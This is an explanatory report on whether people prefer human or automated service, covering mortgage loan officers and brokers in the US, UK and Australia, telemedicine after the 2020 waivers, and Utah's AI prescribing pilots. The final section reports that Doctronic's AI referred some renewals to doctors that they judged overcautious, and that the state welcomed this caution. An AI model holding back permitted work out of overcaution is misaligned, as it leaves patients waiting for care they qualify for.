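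All the loan officers in the study were human, so it doesn't measure the difference between people and software. A borrower who talks to someone at a call centre 1,000 miles away may get little of the benefit of a local officer. Software might also supply some of what local officers know, such as how a particular employer pays its staff. Cuesta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Bank Technology Adoption and Loan Production in the U.S Mortgage Market*, found that lenders that invested more in information technology approved more applications, so automation doesn't have to make lenders stricter. A local officer makes little difference to applicants with a salary and good credit, but those with irregular income are often right to think a person will handle their application better.

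### Commissions and the brokers' hold on clients

Lenders usually pay loan officers a percentage of each loan. At a hypothetical 0.75 percent, an officer earns $3,000 on a $400,000 mortgage and $750 on a $100,000 one, for roughly the same work. This fits Garg's remark to Fortune that loan officers tend to avoid the small loans that buyers of starter homes need. Since 2011, federal rules have stopped lenders from paying officers more for loans with higher interest rates. Officers therefore have less to gain from steering borrowers into bad loans than investment advisors on product commissions have from steering clients into bad investments.

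Loan officers would lose income if borrowers went online, but lenders decide what to offer and have good reason to cut commissions. Milliman reports that US mortgage lenders earned $727 per loan in the first quarter of 2026. Saving half of a $3,000 commission would triple that. Lenders keep paying commissions because loan officers and brokers bring in borrowers, especially home buyers, who often go to whomever their real estate agent recommends. Even Rocket, the largest lender, had only 6.2 percent of the purchase market in mid-2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *Rocket Companies*.

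Rocket is therefore also competing for brokers. In October 2026 it launched Orbit, a program of perks and tools for them (McNamara, 2026, *Rocket ramps up push for broker business with new program*). Its broker division, Rocket Pro, promises in a sponsored article, *AI in action*, that the partner's loan officer will create and keep the relationship with the client. United Wholesale Mortgage, a rival that lends only through brokers, offers them an AI assistant called Mia that makes and answers calls (Mortgage Professional America, *Online lender bets on 47-second mortgages in AI race with giants*). Rocket had added 200 broker partners by November, but National Mortgage Professional's *Rocket Mortgage* news page reported a 19 percent fall in Rocket's wholesale volume, the loans that come through brokers. Some brokers may be reluctant to send clients to a company that also advertises directly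 to borrowers.

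## Mortgage advice rules in the United Kingdom and Australia

No American rule requires borrowers to consult a loan officer, but Britain came close to requiring this. From April 2014 until the regulator dropped the rule in July 2025, a lender or broker that talked to a customer during a mortgage sale usually had to give that customer advice. The rule's introduction and removal provide a natural experiment, though a flawed one. The rule greatly increased the number of borrowers who got advice, but removing it has changed little so far. Most British borrowers also use a broker, which the rule never required.

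### How the rule worked

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British lenders and brokers. Before 2014, about a third of British mortgage sales involved no advice, according to the consultation paper for the FCA's *Mortgage Rule Review* (2025). Many of these sales still involved staff, who asked scripted questions without assessing whether the mortgage suited the customer. Some customers wrongly thought they had received advice.

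The 2014 rule covered sales with any spoken or interactive dialogue, including email and text messages. In an advised sale, the advisor must ask about the customer's needs and circumstances and recommend a suitable mortgage. In an execution-only sale, the customer names the exact product, and the firm warns that it has not checked whether the product is suitable. Execution-only sales remained legal if they were entirely online or by post. Wealthy customers and mortgage professionals could also opt out of advice.

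Britain's rule allowed automated mortgages but made it hard to combine self-service with a little human help. In an example from the FCA, borrowers apply online without advice, then phone because the price of the house has fallen and they need a smaller loan. That call could turn the mortgage application into an advised sale. Many borrowers might have been happy to choose a mortgage alone if they could have asked someone a question along the way.

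### Borrowers who had managed without advice

*Effects of the advice requirement and intermediation in the UK mortgage market* (Iscenko and Nieboer, 2018) examines the rule's effect on home buyers. The table combines its figures with later ones for all new mortgages, which include loans to borrowers who switched lender but not to those who renewed with the same one.

| | Sold without advice | Sold through a broker |
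|---|---|---|
| Home buyers, before the 2014 rule | about 25% | about 50% |
| Home buyers, after the rule | about 2% | 67% |
| All new mortgages, 2024 | 2.6% | 84% |
| All new mortgages, 2025 | 3.3% | 83% |

Most of the change in advice came within a year, close to the date of the rule, so the rule almost certainly caused it. The FCA reports that around 97 percent of new mortgage sales have involved advice since 2015.

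To find out whether the advice helped, Iscenko and Nieboer estimated

*effect = change for borrowers who would have gone without advice − change for borrowers who would have taken it anyway*

The second term removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general fall in interest rates. Once nearly everyone had to take advice, nobody could observe who would otherwise have gone without it, so the researchers matched earlier borrowers to later ones with similar characteristics, such as income, credit score and property.

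The rule had almost no effect on what these borrowers paid. Their borrowing costs fell by about 5 basis points or rose by 6, depending on how soon they moved to a new deal after their first one ended. On a £152,000 loan, 5 basis points is about £6 a month. The share of these borrowers who chose a dominated mortgage also rose, from 11 to about 17 percent. A mortgage is dominated if the borrower qualified for another with the same features that was cheaper in at least one respect and no more expensive in any other.

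Borrowers in this group were therefore not measurably worse off without an advisor. The FCA's consumer research also found no significant change in arrears or early repayment charges. But borrowers who went without advice tended to have higher incomes and more experience of financial products, and to borrow less relative to their income. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a nervous first-time buyer with irregular earnings would manage alone. The researchers also had no measure of whether a mortgage suited the borrower, which is what the advice was meant to ensure.

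The term "advised" is imprecise. In mystery shopping for the FCA's *Embedding the Mortgage Market Review* (2015), 19 percent of the shoppers received no advice but believed they had. Customers who can't tell whether they received advice are poorly placed to judge its quality.

### Lifting the requirement

The FCA first loosened the rule in 2020, allowing more conversation before a firm had to give advice. The advised share stayed above 95 percent. Firms told the FCA that they still weren't sure when they had to give advice, and found it safer to send customers to an advisor.

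On 22 July 2025 the FCA removed, for most sales, the trigger that made advice compulsory when a customer talked to the firm. These customers can now buy without advice, but they must explicitly choose to after a warning about the protection they are giving up. Advice remains compulsory in some riskier cases, such as equity release, which lets older owners borrow against their homes, and loans mainly for debt consolidation. Lenders mostly supported the change and brokers mostly opposed it, partly because they expected to lose income.

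Tuahene (2026), in *Slight rise in non-advised mortgage sales, FCA data shows*, reports that 3.3 percent of new mortgages in 2025 involved no advice, up from 2.6 percent in 2024. On 1.08 million mortgages, that is a rise of about 7,600. The new rules applied for only about the last five months of 2025. Even if they caused the whole increase, and sales were spread evenly over the year, only about 4.2 percent of new mortgages in those months would have involved no advice.

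This doesn't show that borrowers want advice, because many may never have had the new option. Lenders don't have to offer it, and the FCA expected them to adopt it slowly. Lenders also have little to gain from it, since the FCA estimates that replacing advice with a shorter conversation saves a firm £15 to £31 of staff time, and the employee who arranges the sale needs the same level of qualification either way. As a hypothetical example, if one in 200 unadvised customers won £5,000 in compensation, the average cost would be £25 a sale, about as much as the firm had saved.

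Some lenders raised concerns with the FCA about how the Financial Ombudsman, which settles customers' complaints, would interpret the new rules. Under these rules, firms must consider how to identify execution-only customers who may need advice to avoid harm. The FCA has since proposed rewriting its mortgage rules again. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA's Mortgage Rules Revamp Could Boost Misselling Risk* fear the changes could expose buyers to mis-selling.

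A better test will be possible if only some lenders adopt the option. If large numbers of their borrowers start buying without advice, the old rule and lenders' fear of claims were holding them back. If those lenders promote the option and few borrowers take it, the more likely explanation is that borrowers prefer advice or have good reason to want help.

The popularity of brokers limits how much any of this can matter. Even if every borrower who went directly to a lender gave up advice, five in six new mortgages would still involve a broker. Brokers almost never sell without advice, so nearly all of the 3.3 percent must come from the 17 percent of borrowers who went direct. About one in five direct borrowers therefore went without advice in 2025, compared with one in six in 2024 and, among home buyers, one in thirteen just after the 2014 rule. Going without advice has become more common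 among direct borrowers, but there are fewer of them.

### Renewing with the same lender

British borrowers go without advice far more often when they renew a mortgage than when they take out a new one. Most British mortgages fix the interest rate for two to five years, after which the borrower has to find a new deal or pay the lender's usually higher standard rate. Of about 1.6 million borrowers who took a new deal in 2024, 83 percent stayed with their lender. About 47 percent of these renewals involve advice, which implies that roughly 700,000 borrowers a year renew without it. About 36,000 borrowers took out a new mortgage without advice in 2025.

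The 2014 rule also applied to renewals, so it can't explain the difference. The more likely reason, as with refinancing in the United States, is that a renewal is simpler than a purchase. The borrower needs no legal work or valuation, and usually no new affordability check.

The FCA notes that people who renew without advice may have simpler circumstances than those who take it. Some may also be paying more than they need to. One brokerage told the FCA that customers renew alone because they assume their lender's offer is the cheapest, when a broker might have found a better one.

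### Choosing a broker

A borrower could satisfy the 2014 rule by talking to an advisor employed by the lender, but that advisor would recommend only the lender's own products. The average borrower in 2015 qualified for more than 400 products across the market. Borrowers who had to get advice anyway therefore had a reason to choose an advisor who could compare lenders.

Iscenko and Nieboer estimate that the rule raised broker use by 63 percentage points, from 2 percent, among borrowers who would otherwise have gone without advice. These borrowers were about a quarter of home buyers, so the shift would explain about 16 points of the 17-point rise in brokers' overall share, from 50 to 67 percent. This estimate is less certain than the ones for cost because it is hard to tell whether broker use in the two groups had been following similar trends, and brokers had been gaining share since 2012.

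Brokers kept gaining market share after the rule had taken full effect. By 2023, about 90 percent of first-time buyers and 78 percent of home movers used one. The 90 percent figure is sometimes quoted for the whole market, but the share there is closer to 83 percent. The rule may have introduced many borrowers to brokers, but it didn't change, so it can't easily explain why their share kept rising for years.

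Lenders differ in how they treat a past missed payment or an unusual property, and a broker who knows these differences can help a borrower avoid rejection. Brokers may also know which lenders are processing applications quickly. These practical advantages are part of the quality gap, and a website with the same information could provide some of them.

Trust matters too, but borrowers seem to rely on other people's experience more than their own comparisons. In a 2022 FCA survey, the most common influences on broker choice were a recommendation from a friend or relative, at 39 percent, and a good experience with the same broker, at 35 percent. In an earlier survey, only 3 percent of recent borrowers had spoken to more than one broker. Many borrowers also believe a broker is more likely than a lender's advisor to be on their side.

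### A price borrowers don't see

Lenders pay brokers a commission, which averaged £980 per brokered mortgage in 2024, and some brokers also charge the customer a fee. These fees averaged £220 across all brokered mortgages and £510 among borrowers who paid one, so about 43 percent of borrowers with brokered mortgages paid a fee.

So the broker receives about £1,200 in all, but the borrower directly pays at most £220 of it, and often nothing. British lenders offer fixed products and don't negotiate, so a borrower who goes direct can't ask for the unpaid commission as a discount. On a £200,000 mortgage with a two-year deal, the £980 commission is worth about a quarter of a percentage point a year. If the lender charges direct and brokered customers the same rate, the price gap in the choice rule is close to zero, and even a slight preference for a person is enough to keep the customer with a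 broker.

Lenders have much more to gain than borrowers when people take out mortgages without a broker. The FCA calculates that a fall of one percentage point in brokers' share would save lenders about £12.7 million a year in commissions and borrowers £2.8 million in fees. A lender could share its saving by offering cheaper direct loans, and some products are available only directly. But most lenders rely on brokers for much of their business and compete for it on commission and speed of service, so they have a reason not to undercut brokers too openly.

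High broker use is therefore weak evidence that borrowers like dealing with people. The 43 percent who pay a fee are better evidence, since many brokers charge nothing. But some of them have complicated finances that take more work, and others may not have known a free broker was available.

A lender could test whether borrowers use brokers because the cost is hidden or because they value the service by offering direct customers a discount equal to the commission. Borrowers who then went direct would have been using brokers because the cost was hidden. For those who still used a broker, the service would be worth the £980 commission, but the test wouldn't show whether they valued the person or the search. Isolating the preference for a person would require comparing human brokers with an automated one that searched the same lenders, offered the same recourse and charged the same price.

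### Whether brokers find cheaper loans

The hidden cost would matter less if brokers saved their clients more than they were paid. Iscenko and Nieboer compared brokered and direct loans taken out between late 2014 and mid-2016 by similar home buyers who had all received advice. Over five years, including the lender's fees, brokered loans cost 0.2 percentage points a year less if the borrower moved to a new deal promptly, or about £400 a year on a £200,000 mortgage. If the borrower let the loan revert to the lender's standard rate, the advantage disappeared. Roughly 80 percent of borrowers switch within a year of their deal ending, so most would keep some of the saving.

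There are several reasons to be cautious about the 0.2 points:

- The unadjusted gap was only 0.05 points. The rest comes from adjusting for differences between the two groups of borrowers, and depends on the researchers having captured the important ones.
- Brokers' clients were 14 percentage points more likely to fix their rate for only two years. Two-year deals usually start cheaper but leave the borrower exposed sooner if rates rise. They also bring clients back sooner, and the broker may earn another commission.
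- The cost measure appears to leave out the broker's own fee. A £510 fee spread over two years would take £255 of the £400 annual saving.

Dominated mortgages, which cost more than an otherwise identical product, are harder to excuse. Iscenko and Nieboer estimate that about 35 percent of advised home buyers would choose one if they all went directly to lenders, and that using a broker lowers that share by only about one percentage point. Some brokers may have had good reasons, such as a lender that was quicker or more likely to approve the loan. But software is well suited to finding the cheapest of several otherwise identical products, and nearly a third of advised borrowers did not get it.

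The two halves of the study are also hard to reconcile. If 63 percent of the previously unadvised borrowers moved to brokers and each saved 0.2 points, the group's average cost should have fallen by about 0.13 points, more than twice the largest fall the researchers found. The researchers suggest these borrowers could already find a good deal alone. If so, brokers save money mainly for people who would otherwise choose badly, and the people most able to use an automated service would lose the least by leaving their broker.

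Results also depend on which broker a borrower picks. *Six of One…?* (2018), another FCA study, found that brokers who deal with more lenders sell cheaper mortgages on average. Customers can't easily see how widely a broker has searched, and a friend's recommendation is little help because the friend probably doesn't know either.

### Australia's record broker share

Australia has never required borrowers to take advice, yet its brokers have about as large a share of the mortgage market as Britain's. *Mortgage broker market share hits new heights* (Ell, 2026) reports that they arranged a record 81.7 percent of new home loans in the September quarter of 2026, up from 77.6 percent in June 2025. The research firm Cotality collected the figures for the brokers' trade association. Brokers evidently do not need an advice requirement to dominate a mortgage market, so something else must explain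 why they arrange only about a fifth of loans in the United States.

*Broker market share hits all-time peak* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports that brokers reached a record market share while some lenders were promoting their own direct channels and total lending was falling steeply. If total lending fell by more than 5 percent between the two dates, brokers arranged less lending than before, despite their larger share.

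Brokers' share of new home loans in Australia also rose over the longer term, from between 50 and 60 percent in the late 2010s to about 70 percent in 2022. In January 2021, Australia introduced a best-interests duty, which requires brokers to put the customer's interests ahead of their own and the lender's. Bank employees selling the bank's own loans have no such duty, so a borrower who wants someone answerable has a stronger legal reason to use a broker than to go directly to a bank. The duty's effect on brokers' share is unclear, because that share was already rising before 2021, the duty took effect nationwide at once, leaving no region for comparison, and probably few borrowers know about it.

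In 2019, a public inquiry into banking misconduct recommended the duty and also recommended that borrowers, rather than lenders, pay brokers. The second change would have directly tested whether borrowers use brokers because the price is hidden. The government adopted the duty but let lenders keep paying commission. The inquiry had cited the Netherlands, which banned lenders' commissions on mortgages in 2013. Dutch brokers still arrange more than half of mortgages, so a visible price doesn't have to drive most customers away. But Dutch lenders must also charge for their own advice, so borrowers there save less by avoiding a broker than they would if only brokers charged.

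Australian brokers disagree that AI will soon replace them. Ashley Fan, a commercial loan broker, told Ell that people still prefer advice from a person, but that a borrower with a salary and a simple loan can use AI or go straight to a bank. Fan sees lenders' direct channels as the bigger threat. Those lenders now have a reason to try giving direct customers part of the commission as a lower rate, which regulators have not tried.

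## Telemedicine and the return to in-person visits

Telemedicine, or seeing a doctor by video or telephone, removes the journey but keeps the doctor. It can therefore show how much patients want to be in the same room as their doctor and how much remote care was blocked by regulation, but not whether they would accept a machine instead. Cases like the AI that prescribes without a doctor in Utah address that question. A remote doctor needs a licence and answers for mistakes, just as a doctor in a clinic does, so the trust and liability terms in the choice rule largely cancel out. A patient should choose the clinic if the value of a physical examination, plus any liking for meeting in person, outweighs the time and expense of getting there.

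In March 2020 the US government suspended most of the rules that had kept telemedicine rare, for nearly every specialty at once, and remote visits surged. Within two years most care had returned to the clinic, but a large part of mental health care stayed remote.

### What kept visits in the clinic before 2020

A doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is during the call, so a psychiatrist in Philadelphia would usually need a second licence to treat someone across the river in New Jersey.

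Medicare, the public insurance program for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people, used to pay for few remote visits. According to *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), an explainer from the health policy research group KFF, coverage mostly applied to rural areas, and even there the patient usually had to travel to a clinic or other approved site to take the call. The doctor had to have treated the patient within the past three years, and a telephone call without video was not covered.

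Medicare also paid doctors less for remote visits, using a rate that left out most of the cost of running an office. A doctor who moved half of the week's appointments online still paid the same rent.

The fourth barrier was a 2008 law, the Ryan Haight Act, which generally requires a doctor to examine a patient in person before prescribing controlled drugs, such as stimulants for ADHD and some medicines for anxiety and pain. Congress named it after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin he got from an online pharmacy through a doctor who had never examined him.

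Any one of these rules could prevent a remote visit. A retiree in Chicago might have had a willing psychiatrist in the same state and still been unable to use Medicare to pay for a video call from home.

### The waivers and the law in December 2026

| Barrier | Change in 2020 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's limits on place and type of visit | Patients anywhere could take a visit at home, by video or often by telephone | Waivers run until 31 December 2027; home visits for mental health are permanent |
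| Lower Medicare payment | Medicare paid the office rate | Medicare still pays the office rate if the patient is at home |
| State licensing | Most states temporarily admitted doctors licensed elsewhere | Licensing rules mostly apply again, though agreements between states make it easier to practise in several |
| In-person examination for controlled drugs | The government suspended the requirement | Remote prescribing continues, and a permanent system starts on 1 January 2027 |

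Congress has extended the Medicare waivers several times, usually for short periods. They lapsed when the government shut down on 1 October 2025, and Congress restored them retroactively on 12 November. Even under the permanent rules for mental health, patients will need an in-person visit in the six months before their first remote appointment and one every year afterwards. This requirement starts in January 2028, unless Congress delays it again.

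On 2 December 2026, the Drug Enforcement Administration published permanent rules for prescribing controlled drugs remotely. Its *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) lets doctors prescribe to patients they have never examined in person if they obtain a special registration, and usually another for each state where they treat patients remotely. Most eligible doctors can prescribe only the less tightly controlled drugs this way, but psychiatrists and some other specialists can also prescribe more tightly controlled ones such as Adderall. Temporary authority to prescribe remotely continues until 15 August 2027, so doctors have some time to register.

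The 2008 law provided for a special registration, but the DEA took 18 years to create one. Backus (2026) reports in *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* that without the registration, even established remote patients would have needed an in-person examination from January to keep getting their prescriptions. A psychiatrist in Las Vegas told Backus that one of his rural patients might have faced a six-hour drive.

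### How much care stayed online

About 1 percent of visits were remote in 2019, according to *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024*. The share reached 17 percent in April 2020 and settled at 4 to 6 percent from 2022. *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023*, a national survey of patients with all kinds of insurance, found a similar share, 4.8 percent, in 2023. Among privately insured people, telehealth made up 5.5 percent of the items on medical claims in early 2026, up from 5.0 percent the quarter before (HLTH, 2026).

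Official Medicare figures look much higher because they count people rather than visits. CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) covers patients who received any service that can be provided remotely. The share who used telehealth at least once during the year was 48 percent in 2020, 34 percent in 2021, 25 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. The October lapse may have contributed to the latest fall, but most of the decline came earlier, while the waivers were in force.

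KFF reports that quarterly telemedicine use is nearly double its pre-pandemic level. This understates the increase, because KFF's baseline, the first quarter of 2020, includes the first weeks of the waivers.

These averages combine specialties that differ widely. *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase for specialties* (Lee, Chun and colleagues, 2025) analysed 539 million visits by Medicare patients aged 65 and over.

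| Specialty | Remote share of visits, January 2021 to June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Orthopaedics, eye care, ear, nose and throat, and similar fields | 5.3% |
| Primary care and many other medical and surgical fields | 9.1% |
| Psychiatry and psychology | 43.8% |

*Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the remote share in Medicare claims for five common groups of mental health conditions was 2.1 percent from January 2019 to February 2020. It rose to 54.4 percent over the rest of 2020 and averaged 42.9 percent from 2021 to 2023. The pattern isn't specific to older people. HealthDay's *Use of telehealth much greater for mental health* (2026) reports that, among all US adults, more than 45 percent of mental health visits were remote, compared with 3.3 percent of other visits.

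### Why mental health care was different

The telemedicine waivers covered physical as well as mental health care, so regulation explains little of the gap between mental health and other specialties. It may explain some, because Congress made remote visits from home permanent for mental health early on, which made giving up an office less risky for a therapist than for a cardiologist. By 2022, 13 percent of mental health specialists saw patients only remotely, according to *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location*.

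The main reason is probably that most mental health care doesn't need a physical examination. A therapist works by talking and listening, whereas an orthopaedic surgeon examining a knee has to move it. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Appropriateness of Telemedicine Versus In-Person Care* (Uscher-Pines, Parks and colleagues, 2022) thought most of their patients were suitable for video as part of a mix of remote and in-person care. They based the decision on the patient's preference and access to a private place to talk, rather than on diagnosis. In a survey, *Perceptions and Use of Telehealth Among Mental Health, Primary, and Specialty Care*, clinicians in other specialties were more likely than those in mental health or primary care to cite clinical judgment as a major factor.

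Mental health patients don't seem to like video more than other patients do. In *Relative Preference for In-Person, Telehealth, Digital, and Pharmacologic Mental Health Care*, a survey of 237 people, respondents preferred in-person therapy to telehealth for both anxiety and insomnia. *Care navigation addresses issues of tele-mental health acceptability and uptake* describes a service in rural Australia where 56 percent of clients wanted face-to-face sessions and 7 percent wanted video. But 69 percent of the mental health referrals were for video or telephone, because suitable local providers were scarce and waiting lists were long.

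Scarcity matters in the United States too, where about 60 percent of counties have no practising psychiatrist. Some apparent patient preferences are also clinicians' choices. In a 2023 survey reported in *Choosing Or Losing In Behavioral Health* (Sousa, Smith and colleagues, 2024), about a third of patients in therapy or on medication said their clinician did not offer both online and in-person visits. Some of the 43 percent of visits that stayed online therefore involve patients who would rather have gone in. They accept video because it gives them most of what they came for and is better than staying on a waiting list.

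### A free choice at Kaiser Permanente

Some patients could choose freely before the waivers. Kaiser Permanente in Northern California insures its members and also runs their clinics, so other insurers' payment rules gave it little reason to discourage remote visits. From 2016, members who booked any primary care appointment online except a routine physical had to choose an office, telephone or video visit. *Treatment and Follow-up Care Associated With Patient-Scheduled Primary Care Telemedicine* (Reed, Huang and colleagues, 2021) covers 2.18 million of these appointments up to May 2018. Waiting times were similar for all three, and patients saw their own doctor or another they had visited recently. They chose the office 86 percent of the time, the telephone 13 percent and video less than 1 percent.

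The researchers then compared what happened at and after each kind of visit, adjusting for the medical problem, age, chronic illness, distance from the clinic and other differences.

| Share of visits | Office | Video | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribed a drug | 51.9% | 38.6% | 34.7% |
| Doctor ordered a test or scan | 59.3% | 29.2% | 27.3% |
| Patient had an office visit within seven days | 24.5% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
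| Patient had an emergency visit within seven days | 1.30% | 1.23% | 1.37% |
| Patient entered hospital within seven days | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.22% |

Remote visits led to roughly one extra office visit per hundred patients, and hospital admissions were no more common. Remote care seems to have worked about as well as in-person care in the short term for the problems patients brought to it.

But patients chose the type of visit, and someone with a lump has a good reason to go in. No adjustment can fully remove the differences between patients who chose video and those who chose the office, so the study doesn't show that video could replace the average office visit. The gap in testing is also hard to interpret, because doctors may have skipped unnecessary tests or missed something that would take longer than a week to cause trouble. Clinicians raised the second possibility as a concern in focus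 groups for MedPAC (2024), which advises Congress on Medicare.

### The price of being in the room

Savira, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer preferences for telehealth in Australia*, estimated what in-person care is worth to patients. They gave 1,025 Australians 15 hypothetical choices between two appointments with a general practitioner. The appointments differed in cost, waiting time, how well the patient knew the doctor, and whether the visit was in person, by telephone or by video, among other features. A statistical model then found how heavily each feature weighed in people's choices, which gives it a price:

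*value of a feature in dollars = weight on the feature / weight on one dollar of cost*

Participants valued an in-person visit 5 km from home at A$18 more than a video call with a small risk of a poor connection. The premium was A$23 for a new physical symptom and A$13 for a check-up after surgery, so part of it reflects the need for an examination. But even for a repeat prescription, which often requires no examination, participants would pay A$9 to avoid a telephone call and A$19 to avoid a video call. That seems to reflect preference more than medical need, or unfamiliarity with video, since 83 percent of participants had not had a video consultation in the past five years.

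The premium is modest compared with other things patients care about. Seeing a very familiar doctor rather than a stranger was worth A$19, so patients valued a video call with their own doctor about as much as an in-person visit with a new one. Travelling 20 km instead of 5 km reduced the value of an in-person visit by A$11, not enough to make video the better option. By the model's estimates, about 63 percent of people would choose the nearby clinic over an otherwise identical video call at the same price.

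People outside the big cities valued avoiding the longer trip at A$8, compared with A$12 for people in the cities. This may help explain why telemedicine is less popular in rural areas, even though clinics there are further away. In 2024, 19 percent of rural Medicare patients used it, compared with 26 percent of urban ones. Poor internet access is also a likely cause.

Americans gave similar answers in March 2021, when Predmore, Roth and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,080 adults for *Assessment of Patient Preferences for Telehealth in Post–COVID-19 Pandemic Health Care*. Respondents chose between an in-person and a video visit for a minor problem that their own doctor had said either could handle, which should remove most of the quality gap. Fifty-three percent preferred an in-person visit and 21 percent preferred video, while the rest had no preference or didn't know. The researchers then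 asked them to choose again if their preferred visit cost $30 and the alternative $10. Only 26 percent of the whole sample still wanted an in-person visit, and 4 percent still wanted video. About half of those who first preferred an in-person visit were therefore not clearly willing to pay $20 more for it.

Of the people who had already tried video, 31 percent preferred it, compared with 12 percent of those who hadn't. Trying it may have made them like it more, or people who already liked the idea may have been more likely to try it.

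### How much the rules had been blocking

The old rules had been preventing a great deal of remote mental health care. The remote share of Medicare mental health claims rose by about 41 percentage points and stayed there after vaccines had made clinics safer. Total claims were only 4 percent higher than before the pandemic, so patients were mostly replacing office visits with remote ones. The change in the law doesn't account for the whole increase, because the pandemic also forced doctors and patients to learn to use video within weeks. A repeal in an ordinary year would probably have worked more slowly. At Kaiser, video was still a tiny share of bookings more than two years after patients could first choose it.

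Outside mental health, the rules reduced telemedicine use by only a few percentage points. Well over 90 percent of visits are in person, even though Medicare pays the same for both kinds. Patients' preferences don't explain all of this. If everyone in the American survey got the visit they preferred, and those without a preference split evenly, about a third of suitable visits would be by video. The actual share for all non-mental health visits is about a tenth of that.

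Much of the difference must come from problems that need an examination, a blood test or an injection, which the survey question deliberately excluded. Clinics' decisions probably account for some of the rest. Kaiser offered a remote visit with every eligible online booking years before the pandemic made such visits familiar, and 14 percent of patients chose one. A practice that offers video only when a patient asks will have fewer remote visits, even if its patients have the same preferences. The practice may also have a financial reason not to offer video, since tests and procedures in the office can bring in extra fees.

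## AI that prescribes without a doctor in Utah

Telemedicine patients still deal with a doctor, but two pilots in Utah aim to remove the doctor from the prescribing decision. In January 2026 Doctronic, a health technology company, launched an AI that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. On 5 October Nolla Health began using an AI that issues new prescriptions for acne.

Both companies started their pilots as soon as the state waived the rules that blocked them, so regulation was clearly one barrier. The pilots are weaker evidence on whether patients will accept a prescription from software, because doctors have kept checking the AI's work. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a doctor was still approving every Doctronic renewal seven months after the launch.

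### How Utah waives its rules

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules that would otherwise stop a company from testing a product. Regulators call this arrangement a sandbox.

A company submits a plan for deployment and safety to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office consults the agency that enforces the rules, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, and all three sign a contract that sets out what the state will overlook. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed even though it is titled a draft, the Division promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also promises not to discipline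 a doctor whose name appears on a renewal merely because that doctor relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient.

In return, Doctronic reports to the state every month and limits the AI to the drugs and procedures in its plan. The waiver lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time for any reason. A company that could lose its permission next year has less reason to invest than one operating under a permanent law. The waiver does not affect federal law or patients' right to sue.

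*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Texas and Wyoming have similar programs and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services permanently.

### Renewing a drug and choosing one

A Doctronic patient verifies their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. The AI is not allowed to change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

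Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a treatment. Utah offset this by limiting it to a short list of topical drugs. A poor choice among these will usually cause irritation or leave the acne unchanged, while Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

Both pilots loosen oversight in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's terms, and *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives Doctronic's price.

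| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Issue a new prescription |
| Drugs | About 190, mostly for chronic conditions | A short list of topical acne treatments |
| Price | $4 per renewal | From $4.99 a month |
| Doctor approves each prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
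| Later checks | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Doctronic's thresholds for doctors' review may have changed. Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample only 10 percent of cases in the second stage.

Doctronic's $4 renewal saves $35 for a patient with no regular doctor, who would otherwise pay $39 for a video visit with one of the company's own doctors. But many patients can get a renewal by messaging their usual doctor, often at no charge. For them the price gap in the choice rule is slightly negative, so Doctronic has to win on speed or convenience.

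### What the first results measure

In May, Utah published Doctronic's results for its first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of the renewal recommendations and asked for more information, such as a lab result, on the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. At these rates, out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would refer about 280 to a doctor and recommend renewal for about 720. The reviewing doctor would agree with about 655 of those recommendations and ask for more information on about 65.

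| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wants more information, second accepts the renewal | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor accepts the renewal | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor agrees | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor finds this overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with the AI about 85 percent of the time, and the AI was too cautious somewhat more often than too lenient. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying that it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

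The state also reports that 97 percent of the AI's recommended renewals were accepted by at least one doctor. That figure is biased in the AI's favor, because only the cases that the first doctor questioned got a second opinion. Second doctors would presumably have questioned some of the 91 percent that the first doctor accepted. Still, they sided with the AI in about two thirds of the cases they did review, which suggests that doctors often disagree with each other about renewals. A fair test would compare the AI with ordinary practice, in which a busy doctor may approve a renewal without contacting the patient, but the pilot has no such comparison group.

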